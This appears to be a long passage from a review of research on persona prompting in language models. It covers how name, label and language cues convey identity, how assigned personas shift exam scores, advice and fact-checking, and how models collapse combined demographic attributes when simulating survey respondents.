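Models often fail to connect a first name with race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) showed models first names strongly associated with Black Americans and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" in only 5 to 11% of cases, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 in 9 to 36%. OLMo 2 7B answered "White" for nearly all of these users. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2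 answered "Black" 99% of the time, but OLMo did so only 65% of the time.

Lutz and colleagues used surnames and gave them to the character rather than the user, so the rates may not apply exactly. But both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the survey results also suggest that names convey less. In OLMo 2 7B, the interview format reduced the average distance from real opinions from 0.14 to 0.12 with labels or structured fields, but the distance stayed at 0.14 with names.

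Names can also convey the wrong identity. The researchers chose the surname Jeanbaptiste to signal a Black American, but a model wrote about "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". Names may suggest class, religion or migration history as well as race, and no first name reliably identifies someone as nonbinary. The study instead indicated gender with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx., which avoids guessing from first names but makes gender explicit again.

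### One identity, several cues

Two studies from January 2026 directly tested whether different cues to the same identity lead to the same conclusions. Both examined whether the identity of the user, not of a character the model plays, changes the help the user receives.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models. Four cues gave a name or an explicit statement of identity, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The other two included a past conversation, written by either a person or a model. The tasks included answering medical, legal and salary questions, judging who was at fault in a dispute, and writing about political issues. The study specified only one trait for each user (age, gender or race), so it didn't test combinations.

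For each cue, the researchers ran 24 tests for differences between groups. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, real conversation histories in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. Whether a study reports widespread bias or almost none can therefore depend on which cue it uses. On tasks that involved judging disputes or writing about politics, explicit labels also reversed the pattern that conversation histories produced for Black and White users.

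Tonneau and colleagues signaled users' identities through names, explicit statements, past conversations and dialect in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue. A given type of cue changed the answers for Black and White users in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98. Different types of cue to the same race produced less similar changes, with a correlation of 0.66. Part of the similarity between races may come from the cue's format, since a line giving the user's name can affect the answer whatever the name is.

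Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they compared the answers instead of the changes. Answers depend mostly on the question, so two cues can lead to nearly the same salary recommendations across a hundred jobs even if only one of them leads the model to advise women to ask for more than men.

In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues in Tonneau and colleagues' study led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race received the more favourable outcome. The result from a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

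A cue can even change the answers without conveying the identity. OLMo 2 7B never inferred that a user was Black from a message in African American English, but its advice changed the most of the three models when the researchers translated a message into that dialect. The model was apparently reacting to the language itself.

### A native speaker in English and an answer in the native language

Language raises a similar problem for personas from other countries. A common shortcut is to tell a model in English that it is, for example, a native Korean speaker and treat its reply as a Korean point of view. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) compared this shortcut with having the model answer in the persona's native language.

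The researchers took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question in two ways. In the persona version, the model read the English question and answered in English as a native speaker of one of the 12 languages. In the native-language version, it read and answered the translated question, then translated its answer into English for comparison.

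One question was about a boyfriend who responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested warning him that if he can't listen, "we're not solving anything".

On average, the persona's advice used more positive and friendly words but was less concrete, less formal and less attentive to the other person's feelings. It also gave less practical help with planning and problem solving. In a separate test, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

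| Recommended action | Ordinary English prompt | Native-speaker persona in English | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Less direct approach | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

Compared with the model's usual English advice, answering in the native language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona reduced it by only 1.8, about a third as much. The main differences persisted when Won and Hu reworded the persona on a smaller set of questions, and when they excluded the less accurate translations.

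This comparison doesn't show which version is more authentic, because no speakers of Korean or the other languages answered the questions. It also tests language rather than nationality, since "native Spanish speaker" covers people from Mexico, Spain and Argentina. The prompt gives no age, gender or class either.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared older models with real people, using the World Values Survey. The researchers built 303 Egyptian personas from respondents' region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and matched them with 303 Americans who differed only in region. The models answered 30 questions in both English and Arabic. Their score gives full credit for the respondent's answer and partial credit for a nearby one, and it leaves out questions on which a matched pair agreed.

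Switching from English to Arabic raised GPT-3.5's score for the Egyptians from 47.1 to 50.2 out of 100. The switch lowered the score of Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English, from 48.0 to 44.7. GPT-3.5 scored 66.0 for the Americans in English, so Arabic closed only a small part of the gap between the countries. Whether the native language helps seems to depend on how much the model has learned from text in that language.

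### When a result describes the template

Even the format that did best for Lutz and colleagues can fail in another task. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, and compared the ratings with those of real people from the stated group. They tried both a direct profile and an interview format that followed Lutz and colleagues. For all 16 groups, models tuned to follow instructions matched the group's ratings less closely with an interview-format profile than with no profile. For Black raters, similarity fell by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the interview format, and by 0.027 with the direct profile. In base models, which are trained only to predict text, profiles in either format brought the ratings closer to those of every group.

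Smaller changes, such as rewording a prompt without changing its information, matter too. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three such wordings of a demographic prompt. In one simulated experiment, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 13.3 percentage points across the wordings, over half the 24.4-point range across four designs for the simulated participants. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that persona effects measured with one wording can be worse at predicting effects under another. A new prompt also doesn't necessarily make a model use an attribute it has ignored.

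A difference between groups is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents them unless it persists across several templates. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking whether the model recognises the identity each cue is meant to convey. They also recommend reporting results for each cue separately, because an average can hide a difference that reverses between cues. In Llama 3.3 70B, replacing a label with a name changed the number of distinctive words more than twice as much as replacing a White persona with a Hispanic one. Two studies of that model could easily produce different results about how much it stereotypes Hispanic people just because one used "a Hispanic woman" and the other used "Ms. Garcia".

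## How an assigned identity changes conduct in tasks

Unlike self-descriptions, most tasks give a persona no reason to talk about identity. If the 62-year-old engineer from the opening example has to calculate the load on a beam, her gender and nationality shouldn't change the answer. If she has to say whether she supports a higher retirement age, her profile may well matter. Experiments with tasks can therefore reveal when a profile wrongly changes an answer it has no bearing on, and when it fails to change an answer on which real people differ.

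### Lower exam scores

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the first fault. It used models from 2023, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers assigned 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5 based on race, gender, religion, disability or politics, each described by a single label such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican". The model then answered questions from 24 datasets, most of them multiple-choice exams in subjects such as physics, law and world history. The researchers worded the persona instruction in three ways and ran each version three times. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored no differently from a prompt without a persona.

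The physically disabled and religious personas scored on average at least 35% lower than the "human" persona. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60 to 39 correct answers counts as 35%. The religious persona's score fell by 69% on college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

When the researchers asked directly who was better at maths, ChatGPT-3.5 replied that disability had nothing to do with it. When assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, it gave replies such as "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations". Refusals to answer accounted for 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's.

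For the personas based on race, gender or politics, such replies made up less than 11% of the errors. The rest were wrong answers that gave no sign of a stereotype. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter on the college mathematics questions it attempted in both roles, yet someone reading any single answer would have had no reason to suspect that the persona had affected it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used one run of a 99-question test.

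The instructions may have contributed. One was that the model's responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". When the persona is only a group label, the model has to infer those abilities, possibly from a stereotype. This could explain how a model can reject a stereotype in conversation but still act on it in a role.

### When a second attribute helps

Gupta and colleagues also tested 13 personas that combined two labels. When one label lowered scores a lot and the other hardly did, the combination scored between the two. When both labels lowered scores, as with a physically disabled religious person, the combination did better than either label alone. If the two drops had added up, it would have done worse than both. The researchers suggest that the two labels cause errors on different questions, so each partly offsets the other. They didn't test this explanation,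 and the result comes from a single version of ChatGPT-3.5.

Adding an occupation that suited the exam, such as historian or lawyer, helped much more. The table shows how far the physically disabled persona scored below the able-bodied one on four exams. In the last row, both personas also had such an occupation.

| Addition to the prompt | World history | Law | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
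| None | 70.6% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 26.1% |
| Instruction not to make stereotypical assumptions | 64.1% | 35.4% | 5.9% | 32.9% |
| Relevant occupation | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% |

Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes helped in mathematics but did little for history or law, and the gap in physics grew. Adding an occupation worked better, probably because it indicated what the character could do. A general claim that the character was "an expert in the subject" was less reliable, and the gap in history was 76% with that wording. The effect of an added attribute therefore depends on whether it supplies information the task needs.

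### What changed in newer models

GPT-4-Turbo, released in November 2023, was much less affected. Only five of the 12 personas Gupta and colleagues tested on it scored significantly differently from the "human" persona. But newer models weren't always better. The version of ChatGPT-3.5 released that same month did significantly worse with all 12.

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. Its 12 combined personas, such as a 25-year-old Caucasian man, had very small effects overall on commonsense questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Qwen3 was the most affected, and its scores always fell. These tasks differ from the 2023 exams, and the answers were scored against human annotators' labels, so the results don't show directly how far the earlier problem has shrunk.

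Politics had a larger effect when the models, given personas with one attribute each, classified 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. Yang and colleagues measured how far personas within a category, such as different religions, agreed on the labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. In Mistral-Medium, agreement was at least 0.83 in every category except politics, where it was 0.57. In GPT-OSS, agreement was also lowest for politics, but still reached 0.81. In Qwen3, it was only 0.52 to 0.66 across all categories, which may partly reflect answers that vary from run to run.

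Political views can reasonably affect where someone draws the line between offensive and hateful speech, so disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. But the models' written reasoning also showed signs of caricature. All three models used much simpler language when reasoning as a persona with no formal education than as one with higher education.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant may explain some of the differences between models. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured how 57 attributes shifted opinions, decisions and social judgments in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example replies strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Attempts to predict the changes in one model from those in another did worse,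 in 40 of 42 cases, than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect by the same factor. A model that no longer penalises one identity may therefore still penalise another.

### Six detailed personas

Most of these experiments used one or two identity labels. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) gave more detailed characters to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3n.

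The first part of the study used no personas. The models answered 20 questions about each of six intersectional classes, such as "gender, race and public health" or "disability, region and access to education". A program converted the answers into embeddings and measured how closely identities such as "Black woman" were associated with attributes such as leadership. It took separate measurements for single words, words in context and whole sentences.

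In the second part, the models answered five general questions, such as what makes someone suitable for a leadership role, with and without each of six personas. Arimanda and colleagues classed three of these as marginalized:

- a Black woman with a disability in corporate America
- a gay teacher in a rural school who advocates for inclusion
- an elderly immigrant woman who runs a small business in a conservative town

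They classed the other three as structurally advantaged:

- a middle-aged unemployed man from a low-income rural background
- a conservative immigrant father who is critical of modern education
- a young male gamer who spends most of his time online

The effect of a persona was the association score with the persona minus the score for the same question without it, averaged over the three measures. In all five models and on all five questions, the score fell for every marginalized persona and rose for every advantaged one. Averaged over the questions, the changes ranged from −0.158 for the Black woman in DeepSeek-R1 to +0.163 for the conservative father in GPT-4o. Llama 4's average changes were all within 0.085 of zero.

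Arimanda and colleagues interpret a rise as stronger bias. In one high-scoring answer, the conservative father says that leaders need "networks from top schools". But they describe positive values of the underlying scores as stereotypical in the introduction and as anti-stereotypical in the results section. If the results section is right, a rise would mean less stereotyping. The scores show that the two sets of personas moved the text in different directions, but given this contradiction and the lack of human ratings, it is unclear which set made the text more stereotyped.

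The results also don't show whether combining identities has an effect, because every persona had more than one attribute. Several profiles include opinions as well as identities, so the father's answers may reflect his stated views on education more than his being an immigrant. Counting an unemployed man from a poor rural background as advantaged is debatable.

The choice of classes also limits the first part of the study. Arimanda and colleagues started with 20 and chose six partly because the models' answers about them had high bias scores. Even if all 20 had the same true level of bias, the six that scored highest in a noisy test would look worse than average. So the results can't show how common such bias is across intersectional identities, and the researchers limit their claims to comparisons between models and personas. The selection matters less for the second part, which compares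 answers to the same general questions with and without a persona. The main weaknesses of that part are that it is unclear what the score means and that the characters are few and hand-picked.

### One attribute alone and in combination

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of an attribute both alone and within a combination, a comparison that *Invisible Influences* lacks. The user states an age range, a culture and a gender, then describes an emotional experience. The model doesn't play a character, so the results concern how models treat people with combined identities, not how they portray such people.

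The researchers built 315 profiles and paired each with the same 300 first-person accounts from an existing survey. Four models named the emotion in each account and, in a separate task, wrote a reply. A scoring program rated the replies from 0 to 2 on several aspects of empathy, including exploration, which means asking about feelings or experiences the user hasn't mentioned.

Malik and colleagues measured the effect of an attribute alone by comparing replies to a user who gave only that attribute with replies to a user who gave no profile. They measured its effect in combination by comparing replies to profiles with and without it, averaging over the other attributes. The table shows the change in exploration for two attributes.

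| | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over, alone | −0.206 | −0.200 | −0.180 | +0.326 |
| Aged 55 or over, in combination | +0.015 | −0.027 | +0.015 | +0.031 |
| Confucian culture, alone | −0.606 | −0.840 | −0.713 | −0.226 |
| Confucian culture, in combination | −0.512 | −0.434 | −0.463 | −0.421 |

The effect of age almost disappeared when attributes were combined, while the effect of Confucian culture remained large in all four models. Much of the apparent effect of being over 55 may be a reaction to any self-description, which cancels out when two profiles are compared. In GPT-4o mini, each of the 18 attributes lowered exploration when it appeared alone. In Gemini, every age and gender raised it, mostly by similar amounts. Culture could instead be crowding out age, as in attribute collapse, but a reaction to self-description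 is the simpler explanation.

The lasting effect of Confucian culture is harder to explain this way. The words that distinguished Llama's replies to these users included "filial" and "piety". These users may have received more remarks about tradition and fewer questions about how they felt.

Malik and colleagues also report that combining attributes can reverse an effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's estimate of anger intensity rose by 0.007 when the user was described only as a woman, and fell by 0.006 when other attributes were added. These changes are tiny, and GPT-4o mini's estimate for women moved in the opposite direction. The averages also don't show how specific pairs of attributes interact, such as being female and from a Confucian culture.

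### Fact-checkers who hardly differ

The opposite fault appeared in a study with much longer profiles. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Costabile, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 simulated fact-checkers based on human participants in an earlier experiment. Each profile had 14 attributes, including age, ethnicity, party, education, income and opinions on climate policy and a border wall. The researchers ran the simulation on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B).

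Each agent checked 14 political or social claims from 2022. For each claim, it chose one web page as evidence, read a summary and rated the claim on a six-level scale from "Pants-On-Fire" to "True". Ten agents rated each of the 70 claims.

The agents' accuracy didn't differ significantly by any of the traits the researchers compared, while people's accuracy differed by age and gender. On the six-level scale, human Democrats chose the same rating as the experts 42% of the time and human Republicans 32%. Democratic and Republican Llama agents did so 53% and 55% of the time. The groups were small, so the comparison may have missed a real difference, but the agents also agreed with one another far more than people did, scoring 0.87 to 0.95 against 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

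Whether the agents' uniformity is a fault depends on the purpose. It can be an advantage in fact-checking, and the combined ratings of the Llama agents correctly sorted 67 of the 70 claims into true and false, compared with 62 for the human crowd. But the agents failed to reproduce the disagreement within the crowd they were meant to simulate. Costabile and colleagues acknowledge both the advantage and the limitation.

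The system prompt may have suppressed differences by instructing agents to use their backgrounds to contribute "thoughtfully and objectively". The evidence summaries and detailed definitions of each rating also left little room for personal judgment. Political identity can matter more in tasks that involve approval instead of accuracy. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that partisan personas polarised models' endorsement of political messages. The left-leaning persona endorsed messages less when they used persuasion techniques, while the right-leaning persona's endorsement barely fell. The pattern was weaker for news than for tweets.

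The two faults could have a common cause, which is that a model uses the profile to fill in whatever the instructions leave open about how to answer. In the 2023 exams, the prompt asked for the character's abilities without stating them, so a label such as "religious" could affect a chemistry answer. In the fact-checking study, the prompt provided evidence and asked for objectivity, so even a stated political party could have little effect on the answer. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing only the instructions. A test could remove "objectively" from the fact-checkers' prompt, ask each agent what the person described would conclude, and check whether the differences between real participants return.

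## Opinion surveys: does a persona use all its attributes?

The simulated fact-checkers had 14 attributes each and still gave nearly the same ratings, but their task left little room for personal opinion. Survey questions about crime, religion or the economy ask for opinions directly, and thousands of real people have answered many of them. Researchers can therefore check whether a model given the profile "Black and Republican" uses both facts or only one.

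Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this with 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 closed questions and 2,524 to 10,221 respondents. Each profile had one, two or three attributes from seven categories: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The researchers kept only profiles that matched at least 20 real respondents, which left 31 with one attribute, 405 with two and 1,355 with three.

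In the main experiment, the prompt asked for an expert estimate of how 1,000 people with a given profile would divide among the answer options. Eight models produced 15.7 million of these estimates. A smaller experiment repeated the test with role-play instead.

### Measuring the distance between two groups

The researchers compared two sets of answers using total variation distance, which is the share of one group that would have to change its answers to match the other. One example is a question about how much people worry about paying their bills.

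| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Difference in points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The absolute differences add up to 44 points. Each person who changes an answer leaves one option and joins another, so the sum counts them twice. Halving it gives 22 points, or a distance of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

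The differences also have a direction, in this case away from "a lot" and towards "not at all". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got the direction right for high earners but moved them 0.55 from its average American, two and a half times as far as it should have. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents' answers differed from the population's by 0.23, but the model gave them exactly the same answers as its average American.

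The next table gives the average distance from the population for four kinds of attribute, taken one at a time.

| | Gender | Party | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.074 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.093 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the differences by gender and party but not those by race and religion, which separate real Americans the most. Party was the most divisive attribute in the model's answers on 12 of the 15 topics, but among people it was the most divisive only in the explicitly political survey waves.

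### Using errors to trace an attribute

A model's estimate for Black Republicans doesn't by itself show which attributes the model used, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at its errors. The error for each answer option is the simulated share minus the real share. A model tends to make a characteristic error for each attribute, such as simulating too many worried Black respondents or too many carefree Republicans. These errors can therefore help show which attributes influenced the combined estimate.

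Real groups' answers are roughly additive, so a model that used both attributes should combine the errors it makes for each one alone. If it used only one, its error for the pair should resemble its error for that attribute alone. The numbers below are invented.

| Error in points | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republican | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | −20 | +10 |
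| Black Republican | +1 | −10 | +9 |

The researchers compared errors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the example, the error for Black Republicans has a similarity of 0.91 to the sum and 0.996 to the Republican error alone. This question counts as a collapse because the single attribute is the closer match.

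Cosine similarity ignores size, so a model that used both attributes at half strength would still match the sum. The comparison also can't distinguish dropping an attribute completely from giving it very little weight, so "collapse" here means either.

In GPT-4o-mini, the better single attribute beat the sum in 78.4% of the contests. The other seven models ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%.

### From a win rate to an index

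The 78.4% figure is not decisive because the comparison is biased towards collapse: the single attributes have two chances to match best and the sum has only one. When the errors for two attributes are similar, all three candidates point in nearly the same direction, and random variation determines which one matches best. The typical margin between the sum and the better single attribute was only 0.023.

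To find out what the contest reports when the truth is known, the researchers built artificial errors from GPT-4o-mini's real single-attribute errors. One set added both errors together, as a perfect combination would. Another set kept only the larger error, as in complete collapse. They then added random variation taken from four repeated runs of the same survey wave. The better single attribute won 40.3% of contests in the set with both errors, and 84.3% in the set with only one. The collapse index places the observed rate between these endpoints:

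collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 38.1 ÷ 44.0 = 0.87

An index of 0 would mean that the attributes combine fully, and 1 would mean complete collapse. The result means that the overall win rate is much closer to what collapse would produce than to what addition would, not that 87% of the profiles lose an attribute. When the researchers used each model's own random variation to set the endpoints, the index was 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.83 and 0.95 across all eight models.

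The models also misjudge the population as a whole, even with no attributes in the prompt. Both single-attribute errors include this general error, so adding them counts it twice and makes the prediction slightly wrong. Counting it only once lowered GPT-4o-mini's win rate to 73.6%, but the endpoints also fell, to 35.5% and 83.1%. Its index was then 0.80, and the index ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across models.

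For profiles with three attributes, the analysis compared the sum of all three errors with the error for each single attribute and the sum for each pair. The table gives the results by model, with each index based on that model's own variation.

| Model | Two attributes: single beats sum | Index | Three attributes: full sum wins | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
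| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

With three attributes, the full sum would be the best match in 67.2% of cases for a model that combined them perfectly, and in 6.6% for a model that collapsed completely. For the real models, it was the best match in only 7.8 to 10.0% of cases. A pair was the best match in 52 to 66%, depending on the model, and a single attribute in about a third. Even the matches with a pair may overstate how many attributes the models used, because their answers for pairs mostly resembled their answers for one attribute.

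GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, answered only two of the 15 waves, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science. Their three-attribute profiles drew on age, gender, race and income, but not party or religion. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, yet it collapsed about as often, so a model that knows each group better evidently doesn't always combine attributes better. The study leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as well as all Gemini models.

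### Race and religion drop out most often

A model that relies on one attribute should at least rely on the one that matters more for the question. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by comparing the attribute that dominated the model's answer with the one that moved real opinion further from the average. The two matched in 53 to 58% of cases, compared with 50 to 52% expected by chance.

But the choice wasn't entirely random. Across the five models that answered everything, gender won 12.5 percentage points more often than its effect on real opinion justified. Race won 9.5 points less often than it should have, and religion 5 points less. The deficit for race appeared on all 15 topics, reaching 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues. GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller deficit than older models on the same questions, but Claude Sonnet 5 didn't. Base versions of two open models already had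 the deficits, so later training didn't create them in those models.

Minority identities accounted for most of the loss. In GPT-4o-mini, "Black" won 19 points less often than it should have, "Hispanic" 22 points less and "Jewish" 23 points less, while "White" won 16 points more often.

This result can be consistent with the free-text portraits, in which models brought up race too much, because the two tasks measure different things. A model can fill a persona's self-description with words like "resilience" or "abuela" and still answer questions about policing or the economy as if race made little difference. Such a persona would be a caricature in its self-description and show attribute collapse in its opinions, so a study that used only one kind of task would miss one of the two problems.

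Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, also found large errors for religion, using a different test. They gave models the profiles of 1,000 respondents from a Pew survey wave on economic inequality. Each profile had 15 attributes, and the prompt added eight of the person's answers to other questions. They then checked whether the simulated answers reproduced real group differences of at least 5 percentage points.

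In the median of 11 open models, religious differences in personal circumstances, such as savings and debts, were 63% of their real size, and religious differences in attitudes disappeared. Some attitude differences reversed. Among real respondents, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the 11 models, atheists were more likely to say so. A simple statistical model fitted to people's answers with the same inputs got the direction of differences right far more often and preserved about half or more of the size of the religious differences, so the inputs contained enough information to do better.

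The same study also suggests that individual attributes still have some effect in a long profile. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed religion and four other attributes, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Across the removed attributes, this share fell by between 7.6 and 14 points, compared with at most 2.5 points for attributes that stayed in the profile. Religion therefore had some effect even alongside 14 other attributes.

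This is compatible with the composition contest, because an attribute that is usually outweighed can still have a little influence, and different attributes can dominate on different questions. But it is evidence against the literal reading that a model picks two facts from a profile and ignores the rest. The models in the two studies also had different information, because the earlier answers in *Necessary for What?* may have given its models other clues about each person.

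*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* compared the effect of an attribute stated alone with its effect inside a full profile. In base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attribute kept only 2 to 10% of its original effect in the full profile. Competition with the other attributes could explain the drop, but the full profile also makes the prompt longer and changes where the attribute appears. The experiment didn't separate these possible causes.

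### Role-play, reasoning and explicit instructions

Asking for an estimate about 1,000 people might encourage a model to reason about broad groups, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the two-attribute contest with role-play, in which the model answered as one person at a time. They created 100 personas for each profile and gave each persona a tenth of the questions, so about ten personas answered each question. For open models, they also read the probability the model assigned to each answer option, without having it write an answer.

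Neither method made much difference. Across five model families, the better single attribute won between 75.3% and 83.4% of contests whichever method the researchers used. Ten answers are too few to estimate a group's opinion accurately, but when the researchers recalculated the endpoints for samples of this size, the index was still about 0.95.

They also tried telling the models to consider both identities, or to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the share of contests that a single attribute won, so a successful instruction would lower that share.

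| | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to combine identities | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 83.1% | 85.5% |

The instructions had no visible effect on GPT-4o-mini, and Haiku seemed to get worse. These are raw win rates, so part of Haiku's increase could come from a change in random variation, but nothing suggests an improvement.

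Attribute order didn't explain the collapse either. When the researchers reversed it, the same attribute still dominated in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Haiku. If the models had favoured whichever attribute came first, the dominant attribute would have changed. The order test covered a single survey wave, and all the prompts described people by listing demographic facts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether models would combine attributes better if given interviews or richer personal histories.

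### Why more attributes didn't improve accuracy

A more specific profile gives a model more information about the group, which could make its estimates more accurate. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's average error with the sampling noise between halves of the same real group.

| Attributes in the profile | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's error | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.269 |
| Distance between human halves | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.147 |

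The error rose a little, but so did the noise, and accuracy was roughly flat after accounting for it. The pattern was similar in better and worse models. GPT-4o's error stayed between 0.171 and 0.188, and Mistral-7B's between 0.329 and 0.356.

Attribute collapse might look like the obvious reason, but the researchers found that it explains very little of the inaccuracy. They estimated the answers of each two-attribute group by addition:

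estimate for the pair = share for A + share for B − share for the population

In the earlier example of women over sixty, the formula gives 55 + 60 − 50, or 65%. Its average error was 0.247 when it used GPT-4o-mini's own figures for single attributes, slightly worse than the 0.238 from asking the model about the pair directly. The error fell to 0.062 when the formula used real people's figures instead.

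The second result somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because Black Republicans' own answers are included in the figures for Black respondents and for Republicans that go into the formula. The researchers therefore took the single-attribute figures from half of the respondents and tested them on the other half. The error was 0.106, still below the noise of 0.134 for groups of that size.

Most of the inaccuracy therefore comes from the models' wrong estimates for each attribute alone, so even a model that combined attributes perfectly would start from inaccurate estimates. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that collapse currently causes almost no loss of accuracy. It would become a practical problem if the single-attribute estimates improved, and it already affects which identities influence the answers.

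If a survey has already asked a question, adding up the published results for single attributes would estimate a small group's opinion better than any of these models. The researchers recommend judging synthetic respondents against a more refined statistical method, multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates small groups' opinions using information from larger ones.

Some of the measured error may not be due to the models. The questions were from 2017 to 2021, but the prompts didn't give the year, and American opinion may have changed since then. GPT-4o-mini also assigned 5.1% of its imaginary respondents to "Refused", an option that only 0.7% of people chose. Leaving this option out reduced its error for single attributes from 0.212 to 0.168, which is still twice the noise. Public survey results may have been in the models' training data, which would bias the comparison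 in the models' favour. All the questions were closed, in English and from the United States, so the results may not apply to other countries or to free text.

### How real groups can be additive and increasingly distinctive

The comparison assumes that real opinions are additive, so the researchers tested that assumption too. Because real people's answers contain no simulation error, they used each group's difference from the population, as in the bottom row of the table on bill worries. They checked whether the difference for a group such as Black Republicans was closer to the sum of the differences for Black people and for Republicans, or to one of them alone.

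Among people, the sum won 44.4% of 236,752 contests, all with at least 100 respondents in the combined group. Noise favours the single attributes here as well, so the sum would have won only 49.3% even in a perfectly additive population with the same sample sizes. On the same questions and groups, the sum won 9.3% of contests for GPT-4o-mini, against 29.7% for a perfectly additive version of the model. The sum therefore reached 90% of its attainable win rate for people and 31% for the model. This is the fairest comparison in the study because people and the model took the same test.

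The researchers also calculated each attribute's weight in the combined result, where 1 means that the attribute has its full effect. Among people, the median weight was 0.95 for both attributes. In the models' errors, the two weights typically added up to about 1, with 88% of the total on one attribute.

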